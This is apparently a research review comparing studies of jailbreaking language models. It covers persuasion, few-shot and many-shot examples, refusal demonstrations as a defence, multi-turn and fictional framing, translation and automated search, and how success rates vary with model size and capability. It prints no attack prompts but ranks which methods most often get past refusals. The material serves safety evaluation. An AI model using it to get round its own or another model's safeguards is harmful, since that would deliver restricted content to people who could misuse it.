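The retest, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), used harder requests and newer models. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. All three models reasoned before they answered. The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. An automated judge rated each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and its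 ratings correlated fairly well with those of two people (about 0.73).

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. The average gain for a principle ranged from 7 to 36 percentage points, but some individual gains were larger. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* mentions one model and substance for which changing a single phrase raised compliance from 6% to 66%.

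The overall gain of 16 points is well below the first study's 39. Meincke and colleagues think reasoning models are more resistant, and the models' written reasoning sometimes described flattery as an attempt to influence them. But the requests changed as well as the models, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to reasoning.

The retest still provides little evidence about severely restricted content because the researchers tried many substances and kept only those for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it selects requests that the models already answered some of the time. The models complied with even the control prompts about a third of the time. On the AI Security Leaderboard, by contrast, the models answered only 17 of 1,440 plain requests, with ten tries at each.

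The log-odds from the earlier account of refusal training show why this matters. In the retest, persuasion changed the log-odds of compliance by

$$\ln\frac{0.513/0.487}{0.353/0.647} \approx 0.66$$

Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a request are 6, so it answers about 0.25% of the time. The same shift would raise that rate to about 0.48%, and even the larger shift from the first study, about 1.64, would raise it only to about 1.3%. Nobody has shown that the shift is the same for severe requests, and individual cases can differ greatly from the average, as with the jump from 6% to 66%. Still, a phrase that changes the answer rate by 16 points when a model is about equally likely to answer or refuse could make almost no visible difference when the model nearly always refuses.

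## Why do a few examples seldom change the answer?

Few-shot examples show a model the output someone wants, which often works better than describing it. If a prompt begins with several film reviews labelled positive or negative, the most likely continuation after a new review is a label in the same format.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) measured how much such examples help. Across eight labelling tasks, eight correct examples raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.5% to 79.3%. The model improved most on a task it had done badly, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, where its accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%. It improved by only one or two points on film reviews, which it already labelled correctly more than 90% of the time.

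Krishna Kumar then swapped the labels in the examples, marking positive reviews as negative and vice versa. Only about half of the model's answers on film reviews matched the swapped labels, whereas a model that followed the pattern would have reversed its answers. The examples disrupted what the model had learned about the two label words but did not replace it.

Other work also suggests that examples influence a model less when it has a strong tendency of its own. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.596 between the strength of a model's prior knowledge and its reliance on the examples. The correlation is moderate, so there are presumably many exceptions. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes one in models that take images as well as text. Examples helped these models, especially the larger ones, give the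 right answer when a picture contradicted what they had learned to expect. But in that case the picture itself supports the unexpected answer, and developers have no reason to train a model against giving it, whereas they have trained safety-tuned models not to give restricted content.

### Examples as evidence

There is still good reason to expect examples to weaken a refusal. If a prompt shows an assistant complying with several requests it would normally decline, complying again fits the pattern better than refusing.

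Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Let $c$ be the behaviour that the examples show, $c'$ its absence, and $x$ the examples themselves. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(c)}{P(c')} + \ln\frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid c')}$$

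The left side is the log-odds of the behaviour after the model processes the examples. The first term on the right is the log-odds beforehand, set by training. The second measures how much better the examples fit the behaviour than its absence. For a request the model has learned to refuse, the first term is strongly negative, and a few examples may not add enough to offset it. In the earlier example, the log-odds of refusal started at 6. Evidence worth 2 lowered them to 4, so the model still refused about 98% of the time.

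Bigelow and colleagues tested the account mainly on personality questionnaires. They asked the model whether it would make a given statement, after showing it examples of answers that a narcissist might give, or someone who thinks life has no meaning. As examples accumulated, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. The equation predicts this shape because a given change in log-odds changes the probability most when the probability is near 50%. In the version they fitted to the data, each new example also adds less evidence than the last. This version's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data left out of the fitting.

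The match is impressive, but the researchers chose behaviours they expected examples to bring out. Agreeing with a narcissistic statement is also very different from explaining how to make a weapon. The study is better evidence for the general shape of the effect than for any forecast about severely restricted requests.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used a related model to test which of the two terms safety training changes. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. The training had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but the model could still pick up that behaviour from examples. This fits the evidence that refusal training leaves most of a model's abilities in place. It also means that when a few examples fail, the usual reason is the low starting probability,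 not an inability to continue the pattern.

Other formulas fitted Arora and colleagues' data about as well as their Bayesian one, so they don't claim to have shown that language models reason in a Bayesian way. In very small models trained on artificial data, they found that direct preference optimisation changed more of what the models had learned about their tasks than training on example replies did, and that it also affected the task it was meant to favour.

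Research has found that the more compliant examples a prompt contains, the more they weaken refusals. Anthropic announced in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) that it had put some mitigations in place and was working on others. Verdict, a business and technology news site, reports that further training to refuse only delayed the effect in Anthropic's research. Classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better. This is what one would expect if training mainly lowers the model's initial likelihood of complying, because enough examples can make up for that, whereas a filter can remove the examples.

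### The examples can trigger a refusal too

Unlike labelled film reviews, examples of restricted content can give a model a reason to refuse, because they put recognisably restricted material into the prompt. Im and colleagues found that hateful posts could trigger refusals even when the model was asked to remove the hate. So although a pattern of compliance in the examples may make the model more likely to comply, their content may make it less likely to. On a hosted service, the examples also give an input classifier more to detect.

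This may be part of the reason changing the examples helped the ToxiLab researchers so little. Another is that examples in an ordinary template mostly specify the form of the output, such as its length and tone. They work well for fixing a reply that is too long, but a model doesn't refuse because it misunderstood what form the output should take.

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of jailbreak methods gives a more direct measurement. Nguyen and colleagues tested prompts containing twenty demonstrations of compliance on the same three small models and 50 requests as their other methods, with one response to each request. The table gives the share of requests that counted as successes:

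| Model | Content scoring, plain request | Content scoring, with examples | Phrase matching, plain request | Phrase matching, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 24% | 44% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 2% | 8% | 2% |

Only Vicuna became much more compliant. Under content scoring, it answered 22 of the 50 requests with examples, compared with 12 without them. It was also the only model that answered a substantial share of the plain requests, so its tendency to refuse was already much weaker. The zeros for Llama 2 don't prove that the examples had no effect on it, since a small effect would probably not show up in one response to each of 50 requests.

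Qwen3's 2% represents a single request. Under phrase matching, its replies without a refusal phrase fell from four to one. This drop is consistent with the examples making the prompt look more suspicious, but a difference of three replies is far too small to establish that.

The experiment has other limits. Llama 2 and Vicuna could take in only 2,048 tokens, so some demonstrations may not have fitted. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the whole experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance, and they don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. The paper that introduced the method reported higher success rates.

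### Examples of refusal

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and Wang, 2023) also tested the opposite approach, using examples of refusal. Before the user's message, a company that runs a chatbot can insert a few exchanges in which an assistant declines a harmful request. If examples work as evidence, these should make the model more likely to refuse the next harmful request.

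A few examples made a large difference in the original tests. Two examples of refusal cut the success rate of attack text developed on other models from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to 0% on Llama 2. The defence was weaker against attacks that could adapt to it, whose average success rate fell only from 65% to 40%.

Wei, Wang and Wang also argue on theoretical grounds that it takes fewer examples to make a model refuse than to make it comply. Put simply, in the log-odds account, examples of refusal add to a tendency that safety training has already created, while examples of compliance must first cancel it.

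Later tests have been much less encouraging. For *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same defence, along with ten others, on six open models. They used unsafe questions from XSTest, a collection that pairs unsafe questions with harmless ones that sound similar. The table shows the share of unsafe questions that each model failed to reject:

| Model | No defence | With examples of refusal |
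|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 35.0% |

One percentage point is only two or three questions, so the changes for Llama, Qwen and Gemma could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek and Phi improved by about five points, and Mistral got worse by seven.

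The unsafe questions came without any attack text, so this isn't a strict replication. A defence that mainly counteracts such text would have less effect here. Still, the Mistral result is hard to reconcile with the simple account, in which examples of refusal should never make a model more compliant. Examples of refusing blatant requests may make milder requests seem acceptable by comparison, but the study didn't test this.

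The examples also had side effects. DeepSeek outright refused 11.7% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 6.8%. Mistral refused 2.4%, up from 0.4%, even though it was also answering more of the unsafe questions. Llama's accuracy on a set of health questions fell from 53% to 36%, although its score on school maths hardly changed. Most of the other losses of accuracy were small, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues rate the defence as one of the better compromises between safety and usefulness.

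A chatbot's operator would normally add examples to written safety instructions, not use them alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested this combination against six known types of jailbreak prompt. They wrote one instruction that gave the model the role of a safe assistant and another that described safe answers as its task, then added three examples of refusal to each. In the table, a positive number means that a larger share of replies was safe after the examples were added:

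| Model | Change with the role instruction | Change with the task instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | +3.9 points | −3.4 points |
| Qwen 7B | +4.5 points | −13.6 points |
| Llama 2 7B | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −1.9 points | −10.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning before it answers | −13.2 points | −15.9 points |

These results are for AdvBench requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen a role instruction and weaken a task instruction. But across all four of their collections, the average change from adding examples was −0.9 points with the role instruction and −4.0 points with the task instruction. The change also varied widely between models.

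These results may differ from the 2023 results partly because the written instructions had already made nearly all replies safe. The role instruction alone raised Qwen3 8B's share of safe replies from 75.6% to 98.8%, so adding examples could raise it by at most 1.2 points but could lower it much further.

Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce the model's role but draw its attention away from a task. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the role and task instructions both came at the start of the prompt and told the model to refuse harmful requests. The study used only one wording of each, so incidental differences in phrasing could also have mattered.

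The study also tested harmless exchanges as examples, such as a question about the capital of France. With the role instruction, these raised Pangu's share of safe replies by 4.3 points, slightly more than the examples of refusal did. At least for that model, showing it how to refuse can't by itself explain the improvement.

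## How do success rates differ between kinds of prompt?

Roles, rewording and examples are only some of the ways people try to get past a refusal. Researchers sort jailbreak prompts into prompt families, each built on one idea:

- A plain request asks for the restricted content outright, and tests use it as the baseline.
- Fictional framing puts the request inside a story or gives the model a character to play.
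- Persuasion adds an argument or a social appeal, such as a claim of authority.
- Translation puts the request into another language, usually one with little training text.
- Automated rewriting has a language model revise the request, often several times and in response to refusals.
- Machine-searched text comes from a program that tries many strings of tokens and keeps the ones that make compliance likelier, usually with access to the model's weights or token probabilities.
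- A multi-turn conversation spreads the request over several messages, each of which can respond to the model's last reply.

Someone writing prompts by hand could use any of these except automated rewriting and machine search, though they may need a translation program for translation. But tests don't always reflect what people write. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, a language model wrote the persuasive prompts.

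Researchers also have no standard way of grouping methods into families. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research with its own tests, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort methods into seven types by how they work. They class one fiction-based method as multi-turn, although Nguyen and colleagues sent it as a single message. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses four families, divided into eight categories and 17 mechanisms. A family's average success rate therefore depends partly on which methods the researchers put in it.

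### Seven methods on three small models

Nguyen and colleagues' results are a useful starting point because every method was tested on the same 50 requests and scored by the same judges. The table gives the success rates under content scoring, which counts a reply as a success only if it gives specific and convincing help. The table leaves out few-shot examples, which raised the rate substantially on only one of the three models.

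| Kind of prompt | Responses per request | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0% | 24% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Translation | 4 | 2% | 6% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting by a second model | up to 9 | 8% | 34% | 20% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | up to 25 | 0% | 64% | 4% | 22.7% |
| Machine search, using gradients | 1, after the search | 18% | 34% | 28% | 26.7% |
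| Machine search, using a genetic algorithm | 1, after the search | 0% | 64% | 46% | 36.7% |
| Fictional framing | 1 | 30% | 32% | 50% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 22% | 100% | 36% | 52.7% |

Persuasion had the highest average success rate, but only because of its results on Vicuna. On the other two models, fictional framing succeeded more often, even though it had one response per request and persuasion had five. Translation had a lower average success rate than plain requests.

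The gap on those two models was probably larger than it looks, because the number of replies counted per request differed. Persuasion succeeded on 22% of requests to Llama 2, counting the best of five replies. If the five tries were independent and every request were equally hard, persuasion would succeed on only about 5% of tries, compared with 30% for the single fictional prompt.

Vicuna's 100% is also somewhat doubtful. Its average content score was 1.0, so the judge gave the highest possible marks to at least one reply for each of the 50 requests. The judge was Qwen3-30B, which had also written the persuasive prompts, and it was instructed to choose the higher mark when unsure. Nobody had checked its marks against human judgments, so the perfect score is weak evidence that every answer was useful. The trained classifier recorded successes for only 18% of the same requests, though it may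 well have missed some, since it also recorded none for fictional framing.

Nguyen and colleagues changed the budgets for two of the methods on Vicuna to see whether the order would hold, and it reversed. They gave fictional framing five responses instead of one, and its success rate rose from 32% to 66%. They cut rewriting by the target model from five separate searches to one, and its rate fell from 64% to 16%.

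The number of responses can't explain the whole reversal, because with a single search the rewriting method also had fewer starting points and each revision depended on the one before. Even so, a researcher could have reported either method as clearly better without changing the model, the requests or the judge.

### The model matters about as much as the prompt

Averaged over all eight methods, including few-shot examples, the success rate was 10% on Llama 2, 23% on Qwen3 and 47% on Vicuna. A middling prompt for Vicuna would have done better than the best prompt for Llama 2. The models differed most on rewriting by the target model, which succeeded 64% of the time on Vicuna, 4% on Qwen3 and never on Llama 2.

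Vicuna was also one of the two most compliant models in the ToxiLab experiment, so its refusals were probably weak to begin with. Nguyen and colleagues point out that they can't tell why the three models gave different results, because the models differ in design, training and the settings used to generate replies. The rewriting method also required the target model to write the revisions and judge whether it had refused, so a low success rate could partly reflect poor rewriting.

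Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with more methods and better-known models. They tested 13 jailbreak methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using 200 requests from HarmBench. Average success rates ranged from 18% to 67% across methods and from 17% to 62% across models. Persuasion succeeded on 75% of requests to one model and 10% of requests to another.

An average success rate can be far from the rate on any individual model. One machine-search method averaged about 58% across the ten models, but it succeeded more than 90% of the time on six of them and no more than 5% of the time on the other four.

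### One message or a whole conversation

Most of these methods put the whole request into one message, but people can also argue with a chatbot, rephrase after a refusal or approach a subject gradually. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the networking company Cisco, compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 together received 6,986 multi-turn attacks.

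Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn tests and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn tests. The models did not keep the same order, as seven of the results show:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
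| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Models with low single-turn rates did not always have low multi-turn rates. GPT-5.4 did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but its multi-turn rate was more than twice as high. Turning on reasoning halved Grok's multi-turn rate, although Conley and Chang compared only one pair of settings for one model.

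The Nova results are the strangest. For all three Nova models in the study, success rates were 26 to 35 percentage points lower in conversation than for single prompts. Someone in a conversation can always open with the prompt that would have worked by itself, so extra turns should not make the task harder. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different material. Conley and Chang describe the single prompts by features such as impersonation and paraphrase, and the conversations by broader strategies such as gradual escalation. They also list different subjects, with profanity and specialised advice prominent in one test and murder and illegal use of forests in the other. If so, the difference in success rates reflects the change in material as well as any effect of conversation.

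The two rates may also measure different things. The multi-turn figure is a share of attacks, and conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average. For Claude Opus 4.5, a rate of 11% per attack could mean that about 11% of conversations produced a success, if the successes were concentrated in a few conversations, or more than half, if they were spread out evenly.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits from results that make unprotected models look unsafe. Its researchers chose prompts partly for their high success rates and tested the models without the instructions and filters that a finished product might add. Conley and Chang say their rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing test data and don't report how the judging combined people and software, or how often the judges agreed. Readers therefore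 can't tell whether a success means that the model gave a useful answer or only that it didn't refuse.

These weaknesses affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between models, since all 15 went through the same tests. The large differences are unlikely to be artefacts of the testing method, unless the judge made very different mistakes on different models.

Conley and Chang also divided the conversations into five strategies. Averaged across the models, each strategy succeeded about 20% to 30% of the time, but within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. In these conversations, the model predicted the result far better than the strategy did.

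### The same families on more models

We can check Nguyen and colleagues' ranking of prompt families against Xu and colleagues' tests, which used a different judge. GPT-4o scored how harmful each reply was, a moderation model gave a second verdict, and people settled the disagreements. Xu and colleagues wrote a second set of requests that overlapped as little as possible with HarmBench, in case newer models had been trained on it.

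The table averages results across the nine models tested on both sets. It also gives the average number of tokens each method used per attempt on Llama 3 8B, including the input and output of any helper models.

| Kind of prompt | HarmBench requests | New requests | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 31.6% | 17.3% | 1,800 |
| Persuasion | 50.3% | 48.7% | 13,800 |
| Automated rewriting, first method | 49.7% | 58.2% | 74,200 |
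| Automated rewriting, second method | 43.4% | 68.7% | 57,200 |
| Machine search | 64.2% | 70.4% | 444,000 |
| Multi-turn conversation | 65.4% | 75.6% | 81,800 |

Translation again has the lowest success rate, but the rate is much higher than the 2.7% that Nguyen and colleagues found. The studies used different models, languages and requests, so 2.7% should not be taken as a general estimate for translation.

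Neither persuasion nor automated rewriting consistently succeeds more often. On HarmBench, persuasion matched one rewriting method and beat the other, but on the new requests it did worse than both. The models, methods and judges were the same in both tests, so changing the requests was enough to change the ranking.

Xu and colleagues kept each method's original settings and limited conversations to 20 turns. The multi-turn method used about six times as many tokens as persuasion, and machine search used more than 30 times as many. The more successful methods generally used more tokens, so the table can't show how much of their advantage came from a better technique. *MT-JailBench* (2026) likewise notes that multi-turn methods may have higher success rates simply because they search more.

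A person typing prompts by hand is unlikely to use that many tokens. A high token count isn't necessary for success, since some of the survey's methods that put a request into a fixed format use fewer tokens and did well on older models. But the averages for rewriting and search come from software that can keep trying long after most people would have given up.

### Which differences hold up

The best-supported difference is that translation prompts succeeded less often than persuasion prompts. This held on all three of Nguyen and colleagues' models, on seven of the ten that Xu and colleagues tested with HarmBench, and on eight of the nine that they tested with new requests. It also held under content scoring and under the judge that Xu and colleagues used. The order reversed under phrase matching and the trained classifier, probably because both counted as successes many replies that had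 only translated the request.

Part of the reason may be that a disguised request is harder to answer well. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorted failed jailbreaks by cause and found that unhelpful answers were common, while incorrect ones were fairly rare. Even when a model correctly interpreted the hidden request, a heavy disguise could prevent a complete answer. Persuasion leaves the request in ordinary language, so the model has less to decode. The evidence is narrow, though, because both studies used the same persuasion method. Persuasive prompts written another way might have done much worse.

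Multi-turn conversation beat persuasion almost as consistently, on eight of the ten models with HarmBench and on all nine with new requests, but none of these studies compared the two with equal budgets. Cisco's results are consistent with a real advantage for multi-turn conversation on many models, but they can't show how large it is, for the reasons already given.

These studies don't show whether fictional framing or persuasion works better in general. Xu and colleagues didn't test the fictional method that Nguyen and colleagues used. In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and template prompts were among the most successful of the kinds tested on eight open-weight models. This agrees with the fairly high success rates for fictional framing on Llama 2 and Qwen3. But MLCommons left one prompt type based on framing and deception out of its results because its automated judge couldn't assess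 it properly.

Success rates can differ as much within a family of prompts as between families. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested one automated rewriting method with three sets of instructions for the rewriting model. After three rounds, the best set succeeded on 69% of requests to Mistral 7B. At least one of the three succeeded on 88%, so the other sets worked on some requests where the best one failed. A study that tried only one set would report a single figure for the method, and perhaps for the whole family.

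Results also vary by chance among prompts generated with the same method for the same question. Xu and colleagues used each method to generate ten prompts for each of 12 questions. With one rewriting method, some prompts worked and others failed on nine of the questions. With persuasion, this happened on six. Someone who tries one persuasive prompt and gets a refusal has therefore learned little about whether the next would work.

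Jailbreak prompts outperform plain requests by less, and less consistently, than the highest rates suggest. MLCommons tested 11 known jailbreak methods, each in a single message, on 264 requests and eight models. It used the settings that had worked best in trials on three models, one of which was also in the final test. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreak prompts, but it fell for three of the eight models. MLCommons suggests several explanations, including that the models failed to interpret the altered prompts or refused because they detected the style of a jailbreak. The second would fit the earlier evidence that GPT-3.5 refused even harmless questions inside a familiar template.

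Repeating a plain request can also work better than using a jailbreak prompt. On Llama 2, plain requests sent 100 times each reached a 50% success rate, compared with 30% for the best of Nguyen and colleagues' eight jailbreak methods, though those methods were given far fewer tries.

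## Are larger or more capable models harder to talk out of a refusal?

Success rates depend about as much on the model as on the prompt, and people often guess that bigger models refuse more reliably. "Bigger" strictly means having more parameters, but people often use it to mean more capable, as measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. You can't infer how much safety training a model has had from either its size or its capability. The leading commercial models are probably large, capable and extensively safety-trained, so a low success rate on one of them could be due to any of the three.

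### Size within a model family

Comparing models from the same family helps separate the effect of size from that of training, because a developer usually trains the different sizes in much the same way. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, compared models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families, using four attack methods. Earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack, but the researchers found no correlation between size and resistance within families. They found substantial differences between families and concluded that training matters far more than size. ToxiLab's results for two LLaMA models fit this pattern, as the 7B and 13B versions both produced valid hate speech at most 10% of the time.

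This finding depends partly on how HarmBench counts successes. Its judge records a success if the reply is a clear attempt at the requested task, even if, for example, the code in it doesn't work. The researchers chose this rule to separate a model's willingness to comply from its ability. Requests for copyrighted text were an exception, because the reply had to contain the actual text. The largest models had higher success rates on those requests, and the researchers suspect that the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text.

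*HarmBench* also tested whether safety training could make a model more resistant to attack without making it larger. The researchers trained the base version of Mistral 7B to refuse a pool of attack prompts found by automated search, which they kept updating as the model improved. The same kind of attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B, which is almost twice as large. The gains were smaller against methods unlike the one used in training, such as automated rewriting.

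### The gap between prompter and target

How well a model resists also depends on who writes the prompts. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models write them, so that they could measure both sides' ability on the same scale. They tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 open models as prompters and 29 open and commercial models as targets. Safety-tuned models often refuse to attack another model, so the researchers first trained the prompters further to remove their refusals.

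The prompters used four automated methods, though not every method on every pair. Two rewrite the request in response to refusals, one uses persuasion, and one spreads the request over a conversation. Each test covered 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 attempts per request, and the researchers kept the highest success rate for each pair.

They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from maths to law, on which guessing scores about 0.11 and a perfect score is 1. Models of very different sizes can have similar ability by this measure. Llama 2 70B scored 0.33, and so did Qwen2.5 3B, a newer model with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

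Prompters' average success rates rose almost linearly with their capability scores. The highest success rate that any prompter achieved against a given target declined slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest prompter's score, and fell quickly beyond that. After excluding four early Llama models, the researchers fitted a curve in which the target's ability accounted for 83% of the variation in that highest rate ($R^2 = 0.83$).

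The capability gap combines the two scores into one number. If $a$ is the prompter's score and $t$ is the target's, the gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

It is positive when the prompter is more capable and negative when the target is. Using log-odds instead of subtracting the scores gives more weight to differences near the top of the scale. An improvement from 0.20 to 0.30 adds about 0.5 to the log-odds, while an improvement from 0.89 to 0.99 adds about 2.5.

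For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the log-odds of success:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,\delta + b$$

Here $p$ is the success rate, $k$ is how strongly the gap affects it, and $b$ is the log-odds of success for a prompter as capable as the target. Converting the log-odds back to a success rate turns the line into an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

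For Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.41, the published fit has $k = 1.45$ and $b = -0.43$. The strongest prompter was a version of Qwen2.5 72B that scored 0.62, so the gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} - \ln\frac{0.41}{0.59} \approx 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85$$

The log-odds of success are then $1.45 \times 0.85 - 0.43 \approx 0.80$, or a success rate of 69%. With a prompter as capable as the target, the gap is zero and the rate is 39%. With Vicuna 7B, which scored 0.21, the gap is about −0.96 and the rate is 14%.

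Success rates never exceeded 20% when the gap between prompter and target was below −3.5. The gap is roughly −3.5 when the prompter scores 0.15 on the exam, which is little better than guessing, and the target scores 0.85.

The researchers also repeated one of the methods on 50 requests from ClearHarm, a collection of unambiguously harmful requests. Every prompter succeeded more often than on HarmBench, but the curves had the same shape.

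A prompter's success correlated most strongly with its scores on the social science part of the exam, which included psychology and philosophy, and less strongly with science and maths. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good prompters may rely on understanding people, much as human con artists do. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because capable models score well on nearly every subject and a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly.

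Each of these curves keeps the target model fixed and varies the prompter, so the target's safety training is the same at every point. The curves are therefore good evidence that more capable prompters get past a given model more often. They are weaker evidence that a model becomes safer as it becomes more capable, because testing that means comparing different targets, whose safety training also differs.

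The targets that clearly outscored every prompter were commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and these companies may have put more work into refusals. But a curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results for the Google and OpenAI models. This suggests that ability explains a good part of the drop, though safety training may also contribute.

### Same size, different resistance

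The four models that didn't fit the trend were the three sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B. All of them resisted far better than their exam scores would predict. The published fits make it possible to compare them with other models by calculating how often the same prompter, Qwen2.5 72B, should succeed against each:

| Target | MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.21 | 12% |
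| Vicuna 7B | 0.22 | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.40 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 85% |

Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B have the same number of parameters and almost the same score, and Vicuna is built on a Llama model. Yet the predicted success rate is nearly eight times as high for Vicuna. The fit for Llama 2 7B is poor, so its 12% is a rough estimate, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. The two 8B models are also similar in size and ability, and the prompter is predicted to succeed about twice as often against the newer one.

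Safety training most likely explains the earlier Llama models' resistance. Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 2 models are known for refusing harmless requests as well, and that Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training, in which a model is trained to refuse attack prompts. As with the Mistral model in *HarmBench*, that training may have protected it mainly against attacks similar to those used in training. Later Llama models followed the same trend as other recent models, so resistance in a family's early models may not carry over to later ones.

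The table also shows that larger models in a family are not consistently safer. The 70B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have higher predicted success rates than the 8B versions, even though they are more capable and so leave the prompter with a smaller advantage. In the Qwen2.5 family, the predicted rate falls slightly with size, from 99% for the 7B model to 94% for the 72B. Predicting the success rate therefore requires both the capability gap and a separate estimate of how well each target resists.

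### Why small models can look safe

Larger models may be easier to jailbreak partly because they are better at following complicated instructions. When Huang and colleagues retested published jailbreak methods, the methods succeeded less often on some smaller models than on larger ones. They found that the smaller models often failed to follow long, multi-step prompts and gave incoherent or off-topic answers, which the JailMeter judge counted as failed jailbreaks.

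A model that fails in this way hasn't refused, and it might still produce the restricted content in response to a simpler prompt or even a plain request. A low success rate on complicated prompts is therefore weak evidence of good safety training, particularly if the judge doesn't record how many of the failures were refusals.

If small models fail to follow the prompt and large ones are better at recognising its purpose, mid-sized models could be the most vulnerable. Panfilov and colleagues cite work by Brian Huang, Li and Tang (2025) in which the most capable models refused more consistently, while weak ones often failed to produce anything harmful. *JailBound* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three model families. Attacks succeeded more often against Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and the 12B Gemma model than against either the smaller or the larger models tested from the same family. The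 developers may also have trained the sizes differently, so the explanation is not certain.

Being small doesn't reliably protect a model, however. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, sent 73 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, to six open models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. A language model judged the replies, and people checked some of its decisions. Many of the runs never finished:

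| Model | Completed runs | Judged vulnerable | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | 49 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 | 36 | 20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55 | 8 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42 | 7 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 55 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The judge found Gemma 3 1B vulnerable in 92% of its completed runs and Qwen3 1.7B in only 15%. A model with a billion parameters could follow most of these prompts well enough to comply, so inability to follow them is unlikely to be the only reason other small models had low rates.

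The results are weaker evidence about the effect of size. Llama 3.2 3B did much worse than the 1B version, but the 1B version timed out on 31 prompts and might have complied with some of them. Qwen3 4B completed no runs, so we can't tell from its zero whether it would refuse.

The same researchers got a different ranking in another test, which used 94 prompts that mostly tried to override a model's instructions. All six models with at least 3 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 3B, complied with none of the prompts. The four smaller models each complied with at least 29, and Qwen3 1.7B complied with the most, at 67.

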